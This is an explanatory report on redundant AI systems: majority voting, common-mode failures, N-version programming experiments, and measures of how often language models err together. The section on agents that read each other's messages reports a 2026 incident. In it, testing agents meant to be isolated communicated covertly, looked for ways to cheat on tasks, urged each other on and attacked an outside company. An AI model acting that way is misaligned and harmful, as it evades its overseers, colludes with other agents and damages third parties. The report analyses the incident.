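# Using different AI models, prompts and tools so that redundant AI systems fail less alike, and what it costs

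## Why copies of one AI system fail together

Redundancy means giving one task to several systems so that a mistake by any one of them does not decide the outcome. Airlines seat two pilots in a cockpit for this reason. Organisations that use AI have begun to send the same question to several AI systems and act on the answer that most of them give. Each of these systems is a replica, and the replicas whose answers feed one decision form a group. Redundancy helps only to the extent that the replicas make different mistakes. Copies of one system tend to make the same mistakes, so designers try to make the members of a group differ by mixing models from different developers, wording the question in several ways, or giving the members different tools and software. These measures take money and effort, and some help less than one would expect.

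### Three checkers and a vote

Suppose a company asks three AI systems whether the total on a supplier's invoice is correct, and accepts the majority's yes-or-no answer. Suppose also that each system is wrong on 10% of invoices, and that its errors are independent of the others' errors. The majority is wrong if exactly two systems are wrong, which has a probability of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.027 (the 3 counts the ways of picking the system that is right), or if all three are wrong, which has a probability of 0.1³ = 0.001. The vote is therefore wrong on 2.8% of invoices, compared with 10% for a single system. Five such systems would lower the figure to about 0.9%.

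Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, applies the same calculation in reverse to programs that may or may not contain a fault. If each member is right with probability p, a majority of three is right with probability p²(3 − 2p), which is 0.97 at p = 0.9. At p = 0.5 the result is also 0.5, so voting gains nothing. Below 0.5, voting lowers accuracy. If three members are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right 35% of the time.

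Now suppose the three systems are exact copies, with the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which determine its behaviour), the same prompt (the instructions and the question) and the same tools. If their output is deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output, the three answers agree on every invoice. The majority is wrong whenever a single copy would be, so the error rate stays at 10% and the company has paid three times for one answer. It may also be worse off than before, because three matching answers look like confirmation. *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer from Gradient Institute, an Australian AI research institute, mainly warns that a shared error can look exactly like real agreement to an operator.

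Software that runs a language model often picks each next piece of text at random, according to probabilities the model computes, so two runs on the same invoice can differ. How much a vote reduces the 10% error rate depends on whether the model fails on the same invoices every time. If each run has an independent 10% chance of error on any invoice, a majority vote of three runs lowers the error rate to 2.8%. If the model gets the same 10% of invoices wrong on every run, the error rate stays at 10%.

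Most real cases probably lie between the two. Suppose a model always fails on 5% of invoices and fails on about 5.3% of runs on the rest, which again makes 10% overall. A majority vote of three runs is wrong on 5.8% of invoices, because it removes most of the occasional errors but none of the consistent ones. On some invoices, voting makes errors more likely. If the model gets an invoice wrong in 60% of runs, a majority vote of three will be wrong about 65% of the time.

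Sampling one model repeatedly can still help. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) cites earlier studies in which drawing several candidate programs from one model raised the share of programming problems solved, and another in which drawing them from different models raised it further. The usual measure in this research, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if any one of k candidates is correct, so it does not show whether a vote among the candidates would have picked the correct one.

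### What the copies have in common

Engineers call it a common-mode failure when several replicas fail on the same input from one shared cause. In an AI system, that cause can lie in the model or in the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a working loop. Ron and colleagues define a coding agent as the combination of a harness and a model. Models come in families, which are lines of training within one developer, such as Claude, GPT, Gemini or Qwen. Two members of a family may share much of their training without being copies.

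| What the replicas share | Example with the invoice | Diversity meant to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and training data | The model learned a sales-tax rate that has since changed, and every copy applies the old one | Models from different developers |
| Prompt | The instructions ask for a check of the sums, so no copy looks at the bank account number, which is not the supplier's | Different wordings and forms of the question |
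| Tools and sources | The program that turns the scan into text reads a 7 as a 1, or every copy consults the same outdated price list | Different tools, harnesses and reference sources |
| Task description | The purchasing department wrote that prices include delivery, and the contract says they do not | A separately written description, or a check of another kind |
| Services they run on | The provider's data centre goes down and none of the three answers arrives | Separate hosts and separate routes to them |

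A remedy may only partly address the cause it is matched with. Switching to a model from another developer may not change the training data much, and Gradient Institute warns that models trained on similar data with similar techniques can form a monoculture under different names. It advises adding checks that are not language models where feasible, such as human review and fixed rules.

Rewording the prompt has an engineering precedent. Some programs can take the same input in many logically equivalent forms. For such programs, Ammann and Knight (1986) proposed in *Data Diversity* running one program on several of these forms and using a vote or an acceptance test to choose the output. This can help because a fault that one form triggers may not be triggered by another.

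The task description is harder to deal with, and it is easy to confuse with the prompt. Three differently worded prompts that all repeat the purchasing department's mistake will pass it to three different models. Evidence from ordinary software suggests that such mistakes are a serious problem. Bishop reports an experiment with reactor-shutdown programs in which 12 of 104 faults came from the specification, the document that sets out what a program must do. Acceptance testing missed 18 faults, including 10 of the 12 from the specification. In another project, teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a simple reactor-protection program. When the researchers compared the finished programs, every fault they found traced back to gaps and ambiguities in the requirements, but five of those faults appeared in only one program because the teams had read the same unclear text differently.

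### Agents that could read each other's messages

A recent incident involved several of these shared causes at once, along with communication between agents, which a table of shared parts leaves out. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on computer-security tasks, using tens of thousands of agents, and some of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent investigators to OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators relied heavily on AI tools to read the transcripts, and their data missed a small part of the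 activity.

All these agents came from one developer. Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI used only internally. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the internal model played the main part, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller one.

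Some of the agents' shared behaviour looks like a common-mode failure. OpenAI found that severe forms of unauthorised communication became more frequent over a training run that contributed to the internal model, and every copy of a model has the tendencies it acquired in training. The tasks were also a shared cause. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly, and those 198 account for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. METR likewise found that the agents who first looked for ways to cheat usually had a task that was accidentally impossible.

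But the agents were influencing one another, so the figure of 700 out of 1,200 does not measure how often copies err together. OpenAI describes an agent pausing over whether it had authority to act against an outside company, and another agent then posting a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Nobody can tell from the total how many agents would have done the same thing alone. The case does show that behaviour can spread through a population of near-copies once they have a way to communicate. This is a practical concern for a group of replicas, because members that read each other's answers before giving their own no longer supply separate evidence, even if each runs a different model.

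### N-version programming

Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming in 1977. N teams write a program to the same specification without talking to each other, the programs run side by side on the same inputs, and a voter passes on the majority output. The idea came from hardware, where engineers had long installed components in threes. If the programs fail independently, the system's chance of failing shrinks roughly as the N-th power of one program's chance of failing, so a few mediocre programs could in principle make a very good system.

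In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work, and answered questions about the specification by email to avoid giving hints in conversation. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases, with a different set for each program so that the testing would not filter out the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on one million more cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

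Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases, including six that never failed. Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, there would have been about 127 cases of two or more failing together, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on a software-engineering blog. Knight and Leveson put the excess at about 100 standard deviations, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

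The programmers behind these numbers made some of the same mistakes without copying each other. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically valid but can fail in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, handled an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. About half of all the faults appeared in two or more programs, and the shared faults occurred across the two universities. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame. One explanation they offer is that some parts of a problem are harder, so people make mistakes in the same places. Bishop cites a 1985 theoretical analysis by Eckhardt and Lee that supports this. It shows that if some inputs are more error-prone for everybody, failures will coincide even among programmers who work independently.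 The invoices that a model gets wrong on every run are a stronger form of the same phenomenon.

Critics of the result objected to the use of students, and Knight and Leveson pointed out that the program by their most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, they accused some proponents of the method of misstating what the two of them had done. Bishop has a more technical reservation. The missile program combines many conditions with a logical "or", so one true condition can hide a wrong value in another. Unrelated faults in two programs may then stay hidden on most inputs and surface on the same few. Bishop considers the problem close to a worst case in this respect, which would make the tenfold excess a poor guide to other software.

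Programs still did not fail independently when researchers chose problems with little room for such masking. In a NASA experiment with 20 programs for inertial guidance, the average group of three failed only about four times less often than a single program. In a later flight-control experiment, where the programs were better and shared fewer faults, groups of three failed about 13 times less often. Knight and Leveson had said that the method might still be useful, though less so than the theory of independent errors predicted, and the later experiments seem to support this.

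### From expensive versions to cheap ones

N-version programming stayed rare mostly because of its price. Writing N programs costs about N times as much as writing one, according to Shape of Code, and after 1986 interest stayed largely among people working on safety-critical systems. The student programs were 327 to 1,004 lines long, and the students logged an average of nearly 50 hours per program. Knight and Leveson doubted that many projects could afford to duplicate a whole system of realistic size and expected engineers to duplicate only the most dangerous functions.

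The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected itself if they disagreed for too long. On the railways around Gothenburg, two programs controlled the signals, and any difference between them turned the lights red. Both systems could stop safely, and a crash would have been catastrophic, so the expense of a second program was easier to justify.

Proponents had hoped to recover some of the cost of writing several programs. Two programs can check each other on thousands of test cases, so nobody has to work out the correct answers by hand, and each program might need less testing of its own. One suggestion was to order the programs by post from hobbyists. These savings depended on the assumption that the programs would fail independently, which the experiment had just undermined. If two programs have the same fault, they will agree on the wrong output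 and the test will pass.

Ron and colleagues describe it as straightforward to have AI systems write many versions of a program while varying the model, the harness and the programming language. Earlier researchers had to recruit a team for each version. When Ron and colleagues repeated the 1986 experiment with coding agents instead of students, they again found more coincident failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently.

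The costs differ, though, when the replicas are the AI systems themselves, as with the three invoice checkers. A second program is expensive to write but cheap to run. A company can get a second AI system from another developer immediately, without hiring a team, but it pays for each invoice the system checks.

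## Measuring how far failures coincide

The value of a second AI system as a check on the first depends on how often both fail on the same inputs. Researchers measure this in several ways, most commonly by comparing pairs of systems, but pairwise measures can miss failures shared by three or more. The theory dates from work on N-version programming in the 1980s and needs little change to apply to AI systems.

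### Why separately written programs fail together

The students in Knight and Leveson's experiment worked separately, but their programs still failed on the same cases. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain how this can happen by looking at one input at a time. Of all the programs that programmers might write to one specification, a proportion θ(x) fails on input x. θ(x) is therefore the chance that a program picked at random fails on x, and it is higher for harder inputs. The average of θ(x) over the inputs that arise in use is p, the failure rate of a typical program.

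Now pick two programs independently and give both of them the input x. The chance that both fail is θ(x) × θ(x), because on one fixed input the result of one program carries no information about the other. Over all inputs, the chance of a joint failure is the average of θ(x)². The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ).

The term p² is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if θ(x) is the same for practically every input. Programs written by teams that had no contact will therefore fail together more often than p² unless all inputs are equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee considered unlikely in most applications. They compare this to tossing two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under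 another. If someone picks the condition at random, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25.

The excess can be much larger than that. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) works through an invented case with five possible inputs and four possible programs. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. If two programs failed independently, both would fail about 0.003% of the time. In this case both fail 0.37% of the time, because nearly all the failures occur on two rare inputs that most programs get wrong. When one program fails, the other also fails about 64% of the time, because the first failure makes it likely that the input was a hard one.

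Eckhardt and Lee extend the calculation to a majority vote. On a given input x, each program fails independently with probability θ(x), and the vote's failure rate is the probability that a majority fails, averaged over all inputs. As the group grows, the vote becomes almost always right on inputs where θ(x) is below one half and almost always wrong where it is above. The failure rate therefore approaches the share of inputs that more than half of the possible programs get wrong, plus half the share that exactly half get wrong.

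They had no measurements of θ(x), so they assumed distributions they considered reasonable. Under one of these, a typical program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. A vote among five programs lowers that rate about a hundredfold, but would lower it more than a hundred-thousandfold if the programs failed independently. Getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 programs, compared with five under independence.

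These results are averages over programs that teams might have written, and a particular group can do better or worse. Littlewood and colleagues point out that in Knight and Leveson's data, the average group of three was about ten times as reliable as the average single program, but some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

### Two methods with different weak spots

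Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, generalised the model to programs that come from different methods, for instance because one team had to use another programming language or another way of testing. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θA or θB, and its own average failure rate, pA or pB. The same reasoning gives

P(both fail) = E[θA × θB] = pA × pB + Cov(θA, θB).

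The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for method A tend to be hard for method B as well. If those inputs tend to be easy for B, the covariance is negative, and the two programs fail together less often than independent programs would. This cannot happen on average with two programs from one method, because the covariance of θ with itself is its variance, which is never negative.

Suppose half of a company's invoices are poor scans and half are in a foreign currency. System A gets 18% of the scans and 2% of the foreign invoices wrong, so its overall error rate is 10%. System B gets 2% of the scans and 18% of the foreign invoices wrong, so its overall rate is also 10%. If two systems with this error rate failed independently, both would be wrong on 1% of invoices. Two separate runs of A are both wrong on 3.24% of the scans and 0.04% of the foreign invoices, an average of 1.64%,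 while A and B are both wrong on only 0.36% of each kind.

For AI systems, θ(x) can be the chance that one run of a given model, with a given prompt and tools, fails on x. Repeated samples from one model then share the same θ, so Eckhardt and Lee's formula applies. For exact copies with deterministic output, θ(x) is always 0 or 1, so its variance is p(1 − p) and the chance of a joint failure is p. A model from another developer has its own θ, so the covariance formula applies to the pair.

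The joint failure rate of a mixed pair, A and B, is lower than the average of the rates for two runs of A and two runs of B by exactly half the mean of (θA − θB)². Mixing therefore gains nothing if both systems are equally likely to fail on each input, however little their developers have in common. Even when θA and θB differ, the mixed pair can still fail together more often than two runs of the better system. If A errs on 5% of every kind of invoice and B on 20%, two runs of A fail together on 0.25% of invoices, and A and B fail together on 1%.

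Both formulas assume that the two results are independent once the input is fixed. Separate runs meet that condition, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not, because they read each other's messages.

Littlewood and colleagues doubted that anyone could estimate θ(x) for a real software project, since it would take many separately written programs. It is much easier with an AI model, because a tester can run the model fifty times on a question with a known answer and count the errors. But the estimate covers only the questions in the test, and the inputs that arise in use may be harder or easier.

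### What figures for pairs leave out

In the earlier example, a model always fails on 5% of invoices and fails on about 5.3% of runs on the rest, for an overall failure rate of 10%. Different models can have the same rates if, for instance, an error in the task description makes them all fail on the same 5% of invoices and their other errors are independent.

The most widely used measure is the error correlation, ρ. Give each answer a 1 if it is wrong and a 0 if it is right, and ρ is the ordinary correlation between the marks of two replicas:

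ρ = (P(both wrong) − pA × pB) / √(pA(1 − pA) × pB(1 − pB)).

In the example, two members are both wrong on 5.26% of invoices, compared with 1% if their errors were independent, so ρ = (0.0526 − 0.01)/0.09, or about 0.47. For two runs of one model, ρ equals Var(θ)/(p(1 − p)), which is Eckhardt and Lee's variance term rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

Statisticians often convert ρ into an effective number of replicas, N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ). This is the number of independent answers whose average would vary as much as the average of the N correlated ones. The formula comes from survey sampling, where people from one household or village tend to give similar answers. Three replicas are equivalent to about 1.15 independent ones at ρ = 0.8 and 1.67 at ρ = 0.4. If ρ stays the same as the group grows, the effective number never exceeds 1/ρ.

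| Members | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, shared failures | Every member wrong, shared failures | Effective number, shared failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% | 5.01% | 1.54 |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% | 5.00% | 1.73 |
| No limit on members | 0% | 5% | 5% | 2.11 |

With shared failures, adding a fourth and fifth member lowers the error rate by well under one percentage point, and no number of members gets it below 5%.

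Both measures have limits. When two models differ in accuracy, ρ can be low even if the weaker model fails on every input where the stronger one does. If the stronger model errs on 5% of inputs and the weaker one on 20%, including all of that 5%, ρ is only 0.46. The effective number describes how much the share of wrong votes varies across inputs, but a user usually wants to know how often that share exceeds one half.

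The effective number also depends on whether it is computed from the agents' answers or from whether those answers are right. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) compute both in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, a preprint on groups of up to 30 agents, and the two can differ when answers are free-form. In one test, copies of a small Qwen model solved arithmetic word problems and revised their answers without seeing each other's. At 30 copies, the effective number based on answers was about 6 and still growing. The number based on correctness had levelled off, because wrong answers spread over many different values raise the answer-based number without making the group right more often. The answer-based number can also be too low, because agents that all give the correct answer agree perfectly and so count as a single agent.

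Bertalanič and Fortuna also write that independently drawn samples have ρ = 0 by construction. That is true for one fixed question, but across questions of unequal difficulty, the variance term makes ρ positive even if the agents never communicate.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. Overall agreement would be misleading, because two accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right. The paper uses existing multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. On the other, with 349 models and 12,032 questions that mostly had ten options, the average was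 42% and the random baseline was 12.7%.

Agreement on errors matters for voting because replicas with different wrong answers split the vote, so a correct minority may still win or the disagreement may alert someone. Eckhardt and Lee were stricter and counted differing wrong outputs as failures too, since a flight-control system may have nobody to hand the decision to. The random baseline is too low if, as is probable, some wrong options are more tempting than others to any model. Agreement on errors also does not depend on how common joint errors are, so two models that are both wrong on one question in a thousand can have the same score as two that are both wrong on a third of them. The measure is useless for yes-or-no questions, such as whether the total on an invoice is correct, because two wrong answers are always the same.

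### When every member is wrong

In the June 2026 preprint *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen argues that users of several models should look first at the all-wrong rate, β, the share of inputs on which every model is wrong.

Suppose a method always outputs one member's answer. It might be a vote, a router that sends each question to the model most likely to get it right, or a cascade that tries a cheap model first and a stronger one if the cheap model's confidence is low. When every member is wrong, the method's output is wrong too. This happens on a share β of inputs, so the method's accuracy cannot exceed 1 − β. It would reach exactly 1 − β if it picked a right answer whenever any member gave one. The method's gain over the best single model is therefore at most that model's error rate minus β.

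Chen acknowledges that this ceiling was known in earlier research on combining classifiers. The ceiling does not apply to a system that combines parts of several answers into a new one, or to one that passes doubtful cases to a person. In the invoice example, β for three members is just over 5%, so the ceiling is just under 95%, and the majority vote reaches 94.2%.

For two members, β is the rate at which both are wrong, and it can be calculated from their error rates and ρ. With three or more members, the error rates and ρ are not enough to determine β. Chen shows this with three replicas that are each wrong on half of the questions. In one arrangement, each pair is wrong on a different quarter of the questions while the third replica is right, and all three are right on the remaining quarter. In another, each replica is wrong alone on a different quarter, and all three are wrong on the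 remaining quarter. Every pair is wrong together on a quarter of the questions in both arrangements, so ρ is 0 in both, but β is 0 in the first and 25% in the second.

The same thing can happen with the numbers from the invoice example. Suppose the individual error rate is still 10% and ρ is still 0.47, but errors come in pairs. Exactly two of the three members are wrong on 14.2% of invoices, all three are wrong on 0.5%, and no member ever errs alone. The effective number is still 1.54, and β has fallen from 5% to 0.5%, but the majority is now wrong on 14.7% of invoices, which is worse than using one member alone. For three members with this error rate and this ρ, the majority's error rate can be anywhere from 5.3% to 14.7%.

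So neither ρ nor β alone is enough to predict how well a vote will do. When β is low, at least one member nearly always has the right answer, but the group still needs a way to identify it.

### Counting shared failures across 67 models

Chen measured β on 67 models from 21 providers, ranging from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro down to small models that anyone can download. All were chat models, and the pool excluded variants built purely for long reasoning. The main estimate comes from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems with free-form answers, which a program graded by comparing final answers. All 67 models were wrong on 17 of the 330 questions that every model had answered, which gives a β of 0.052 (95% confidence interval 0.030 to 0.081). The best single model was right on 83.6% of the questions, and no method of picking among the 67 could have exceeded 94.8%.

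The estimate rests on only 17 questions. A mistake in the answer key would also look like a failure of all 67 models, so a handful of such mistakes would change the estimate noticeably. In a smaller test on hard programming problems, Chen kept only problems for which the grader accepted a known correct solution, and all 18 models failed on 5 of 63 problems. The answer format makes a large difference. When the test used multiple-choice science questions, each question was answered correctly by at least one model.

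Chen then checked whether the correlation between pairs would have predicted these shared failures, using a standard statistical model called the single-factor Gaussian copula. It assigns each AI model a hidden score on each question, made up of a part common to all the AI models, which reflects how hard the question is, and individual noise. An AI model is wrong if its score falls below a threshold. The analyst sets the threshold to match the error rates, and the weight of the common part to match how often pairs fail together in the data. On MATH-500 the copula predicted a β of 0.021, and the observed rate was about 2.5 times as high (90% interval 1.7 to 3.4).

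Giving every pair of models its own correlation barely helped, raising the prediction to 0.023. When Chen drew random subsets of the 67 models, the observed and predicted rates matched for subsets of two, but the gap between them widened as the subsets grew. The invoice example would produce the same pattern. In the Gaussian model, each member has some chance of being right on even the hardest input, so β shrinks towards zero as members are added. But if every member fails on some block of inputs, β never falls below that block's share of all inputs.

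The preprint also contains some much larger ratios, which Chen rejects. An earlier version of the analysis found that β on MATH-500 was 32 times as high as predicted. That version used the correlation of the 0-or-1 marks, which was 0.53. The formula needs the correlation of the hidden scores, known as the tetrachoric correlation, which was 0.78. Reducing a score to right or wrong discards information, so the marks correlate less strongly than the scores behind them. In the invoice example, a ρ of 0.47 between the marks corresponds to about 0.76 between the scores. Chen's tables still list ratios of 30 and 6 from a smaller pool of 15 models, labelled as overstated for the same reason.

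The ratio of 8.3 on MATH-Hard, a set of harder problems, has a different explanation. Chen used the right correlation there, but it was lower (0.69), which made the prediction smaller and the ratio larger. With the MATH-500 correlation, the ratio would have been 3.3. The all-wrong rate was 0.044, slightly lower than on MATH-500.

### An error floor for large groups

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, a preprint from February, used the Gaussian model to find how well a very large group could do. They consider yes-or-no questions on which every replica has the same error rate e, below one half, and every pair has the same hidden-score correlation r. With enough members, the individual noise averages out and only the common part of the score matters. More than half of the members are wrong whenever that common part is low enough. The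 error rate of the best possible way of combining the answers therefore approaches

Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) / √r),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For e = 10% and r = 0.76, the floor is about 7.1%. Someone who put in the 0.47 between the marks by mistake would get 3.1%, an error of the kind that Chen corrected.

This floor is a special case of Eckhardt and Lee's limit, with a particular assumption about how difficulty varies between inputs. It differs from β, which goes to zero in the Gaussian model as the group grows, because some member eventually gets each question right. The floor stays at 7.1% because on some questions most members are wrong. The "best possible" combination in the theorem uses only the members' answers, so it has no other way to identify a correct minority.

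Turkmen and colleagues report that the Gaussian model fitted their data well. They turned 4,183 medical exam questions into 8,366 yes-or-no questions and put them to 12 AI models. The distribution of how many AI models erred at once was close to the one the fitted Gaussian model produced, including at the end where nearly all the AI models were wrong. Chen concludes that the same kind of Gaussian model does not fit well. The two results may be compatible, since the mismatch Chen found grows with the number of AI models and appeared on free-form answers.

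A model fitted to pairs may therefore be adequate for a group of three to five replicas, but counting joint failures directly on questions with known answers is safer. That takes a fair number of questions. On the multiple-choice science test, no question out of 130 was missed by all 52 models, yet the 95% interval for β still reached 3%.

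## Mixing models from different developers

A designer who wants replicas to fail on different inputs can run each one on a model from a different developer. Knowing a model's developer doesn't predict well how the model fails, so the designer has to test the candidates first. The designer gives models from several families the same questions with known answers and records which ones each model gets wrong, then keeps accurate models that tend to be wrong on different questions.

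Suppose the company with the invoices tests three candidates on 1,000 invoices whose correct answers it knows. Candidate A is wrong on 80 of them, B on 90 and C on 120. If the company runs two models and sends every disagreement to a clerk, the mistakes that get through are those on invoices where both models are wrong. There are 60 of these for A and B but only 25 for A and C, even though C is the weakest candidate. However, the clerk has more to check with A and C, which disagree on 150 invoices, than with A and B, which disagree on 50.

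### How alike the errors are

Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models, using the two leaderboards described earlier and their own résumé-screening task. On the leaderboard with 71 models, agreement on errors averaged 60%. This high average was not due to a few similar pairs, since 97.5% of pairs agreed more often than they would have by choosing at random. On the leaderboard with 349 models, every pair did.

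In the résumé task, 20 models from Meta, Mistral AI, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI rated how well each of 60 résumés fitted each of 30 job descriptions. The researchers rated 450 of these pairs by hand and compared how far each model's ratings differed from their own. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these differences had a correlation of about 0.65. Part of this correlation may come from the human ratings, because an unusual human rating makes all the models look wrong in the same direction.

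The study then used regression to estimate how features of a pair of models relate to the pair's agreement on errors. On the leaderboard with 71 models, sharing a developer was associated with 2.2 percentage points more agreement. On the larger leaderboard, which consists of open models, it was associated with 6.6 points more, and sharing a base architecture with another 7.6 points. In the résumé task, the correlation was about 0.02 higher for pairs with a shared developer, which is within the margin of error.

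Accuracy mattered more than a shared developer on the smaller leaderboard. When both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the regression predicts 13.5 points more agreement on errors, about six times the effect of a shared developer. On the larger leaderboard, it predicts 5 points more, which is less than the effect of a shared developer.

This makes it harder to build a group of strong models that fail differently, but there are less worrying explanations for some of the effect. Accurate models get mostly hard questions wrong, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers may be closer to correct, which would make better models more likely to choose them. Mistakes in the answer key would have a similar effect, since two good models that both gave the true answer would be counted as making the same error.

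Some pairs of models were much more alike than average. Two Llama models from Meta, one of which also handles images, gave the same answer on 97% of the questions both got wrong, which is unsurprising if Meta built one on the other. But Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong on about 22% of the questions and gave the same answer on more than 99.8% of those, though the researchers knew of no public statement linking the two models. A company that bought both for redundancy would have paid two suppliers for models that behaved almost identically on this test. Testing both on a few hundred questions with known answers would have revealed the problem.

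### Effects on AI judges and on hiring

Kim and colleagues also examined two uses of models in which shared errors matter. In the first, one model judges the answers of others, a common practice when there is no answer key. The researchers used the most accurate model from each developer as a judge and counted an answer as correct if it matched the judge's. Every judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because errors they shared with the judge counted as correct. This overrating was often larger for models from the judge's own developer. Judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves, because they marked correct answers as wrong when their own answers were wrong.

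A judge from another developer therefore removes only part of the bias. The study recommends checking each combination of judge and model against some questions with known answers before relying on the scores.

The second use was hiring. In a simulation, each firm ranked applicants with an AI model and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75 to the power of 20). When each firm used a model picked at random from the 20 models, about 20% of applicants got none. Some of them may have been poor candidates for the job, so a rate of zero would not be ideal. Exclusion was somewhat higher when all firms used models from one company, or when each used a recent model from one of five companies, but it rose much more when every firm used the same model.

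A further simulation gave each firm one vacancy and let applicants choose among offers. The applicants whom people had rated highest were least likely to find a job when all firms used the same model, and most likely when firms used recent models from the five developers. Those recent models resembled one another more than randomly chosen models did, but their higher accuracy apparently outweighed this. However, applicants who found jobs got employers they liked better when all firms used the same model, because an applicant whom one firm ranked highly had offers from the others too.

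The newest models in the hiring test date from late 2024, so the exact rates may not hold for current ones.

### How much a change of developer adds

More recently, Chen tested 15 models from nine families, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. One test used a mix of 480 questions from four easier benchmarks, and the other used 200 from MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice set. Turkmen and colleagues also compared models within and across families, using yes-or-no versions of medical and general-knowledge questions.

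| Test | What the figures measure | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, easier mix | ρ between right-or-wrong marks | 0.528 | 0.459 |
| Chen, harder set | ρ between right-or-wrong marks | 0.402 | 0.380 |
| Turkmen and colleagues, medical | Correlation of hidden scores | 0.7–0.8 | 0.4–0.5 |
| Turkmen and colleagues, general knowledge | Correlation of hidden scores | about 0.8 (OpenAI models) | 0.6–0.7 |

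The gain in Chen's tests is small. If two models are each wrong on 10% of inputs, lowering ρ from 0.528 to 0.459, as on the easier mix, cuts the share on which both are wrong from 5.8% to 5.1%. With the harder set's figures, the share falls from 4.6% to 4.4%. A group of three becomes equivalent to 1.56 independent members instead of 1.46 on the easier mix, and 1.70 instead of 1.66 on the harder set.

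Replacing copies of one model with different models lowered ρ much more than adding a second developer did. On MMLU-Pro, ρ was 0.80 for repeated samples of one model and 0.402 for different models of one family. Using models from different developers lowered it by only another 0.02. On these figures, a company that runs three copies of one model could get most of the available reduction in ρ by using different models from its current supplier.

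That conclusion may be too strong, because only 9 of Chen's 105 model pairs are from the same family, three each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Many of these 9 pair a large model with a small one, such as Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude Haiku 4.5, and the difference in accuracy can by itself lower ρ. Comparing models of equal strength might have shown a wider gap between same-family and cross-family pairs. Chen also reports the gap without repeating the runs.

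The figures from Turkmen and colleagues do show a wider gap on medical questions. They are hidden-score correlations, so they need converting before they can be compared with Chen's, which come from right-or-wrong marks. For two models that are each wrong 20% of the time, hidden-score correlations of 0.75 (same developer) and 0.45 (different developers) correspond to a ρ of about 0.50 and 0.26, so changing developer roughly halves ρ. But five of the 12 models in the medical test came from OpenAI and two from Mistral, so the same-developer figure mostly reflects how alike OpenAI's models were. On a third task, deciding whether film reviews were positive or negative, hidden-score correlations averaged 0.90 across the whole pool, so no choice of developers could have lowered them much.

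Using models from different developers therefore seems to reduce shared failures substantially in some cases and hardly at all in others, depending on the models and the task. None of these studies provides a way to predict the reduction without testing the models on suitable questions.

### Three different models or three samples of the best one

A designer who can get three answers per question could take all three from the best available model instead of mixing models. Researchers have disagreed about which is better.

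*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang et al., 2024) made an early case for mixing models. In its method, several models answer a question, and models in the next layer read those answers and write improved ones. After two or three layers, one model writes the final answer. A version with six open models in three layers outperformed GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares answers to open-ended requests. It scored 65.1%, compared with 51.3% for the open model WizardLM 8x22B alone.

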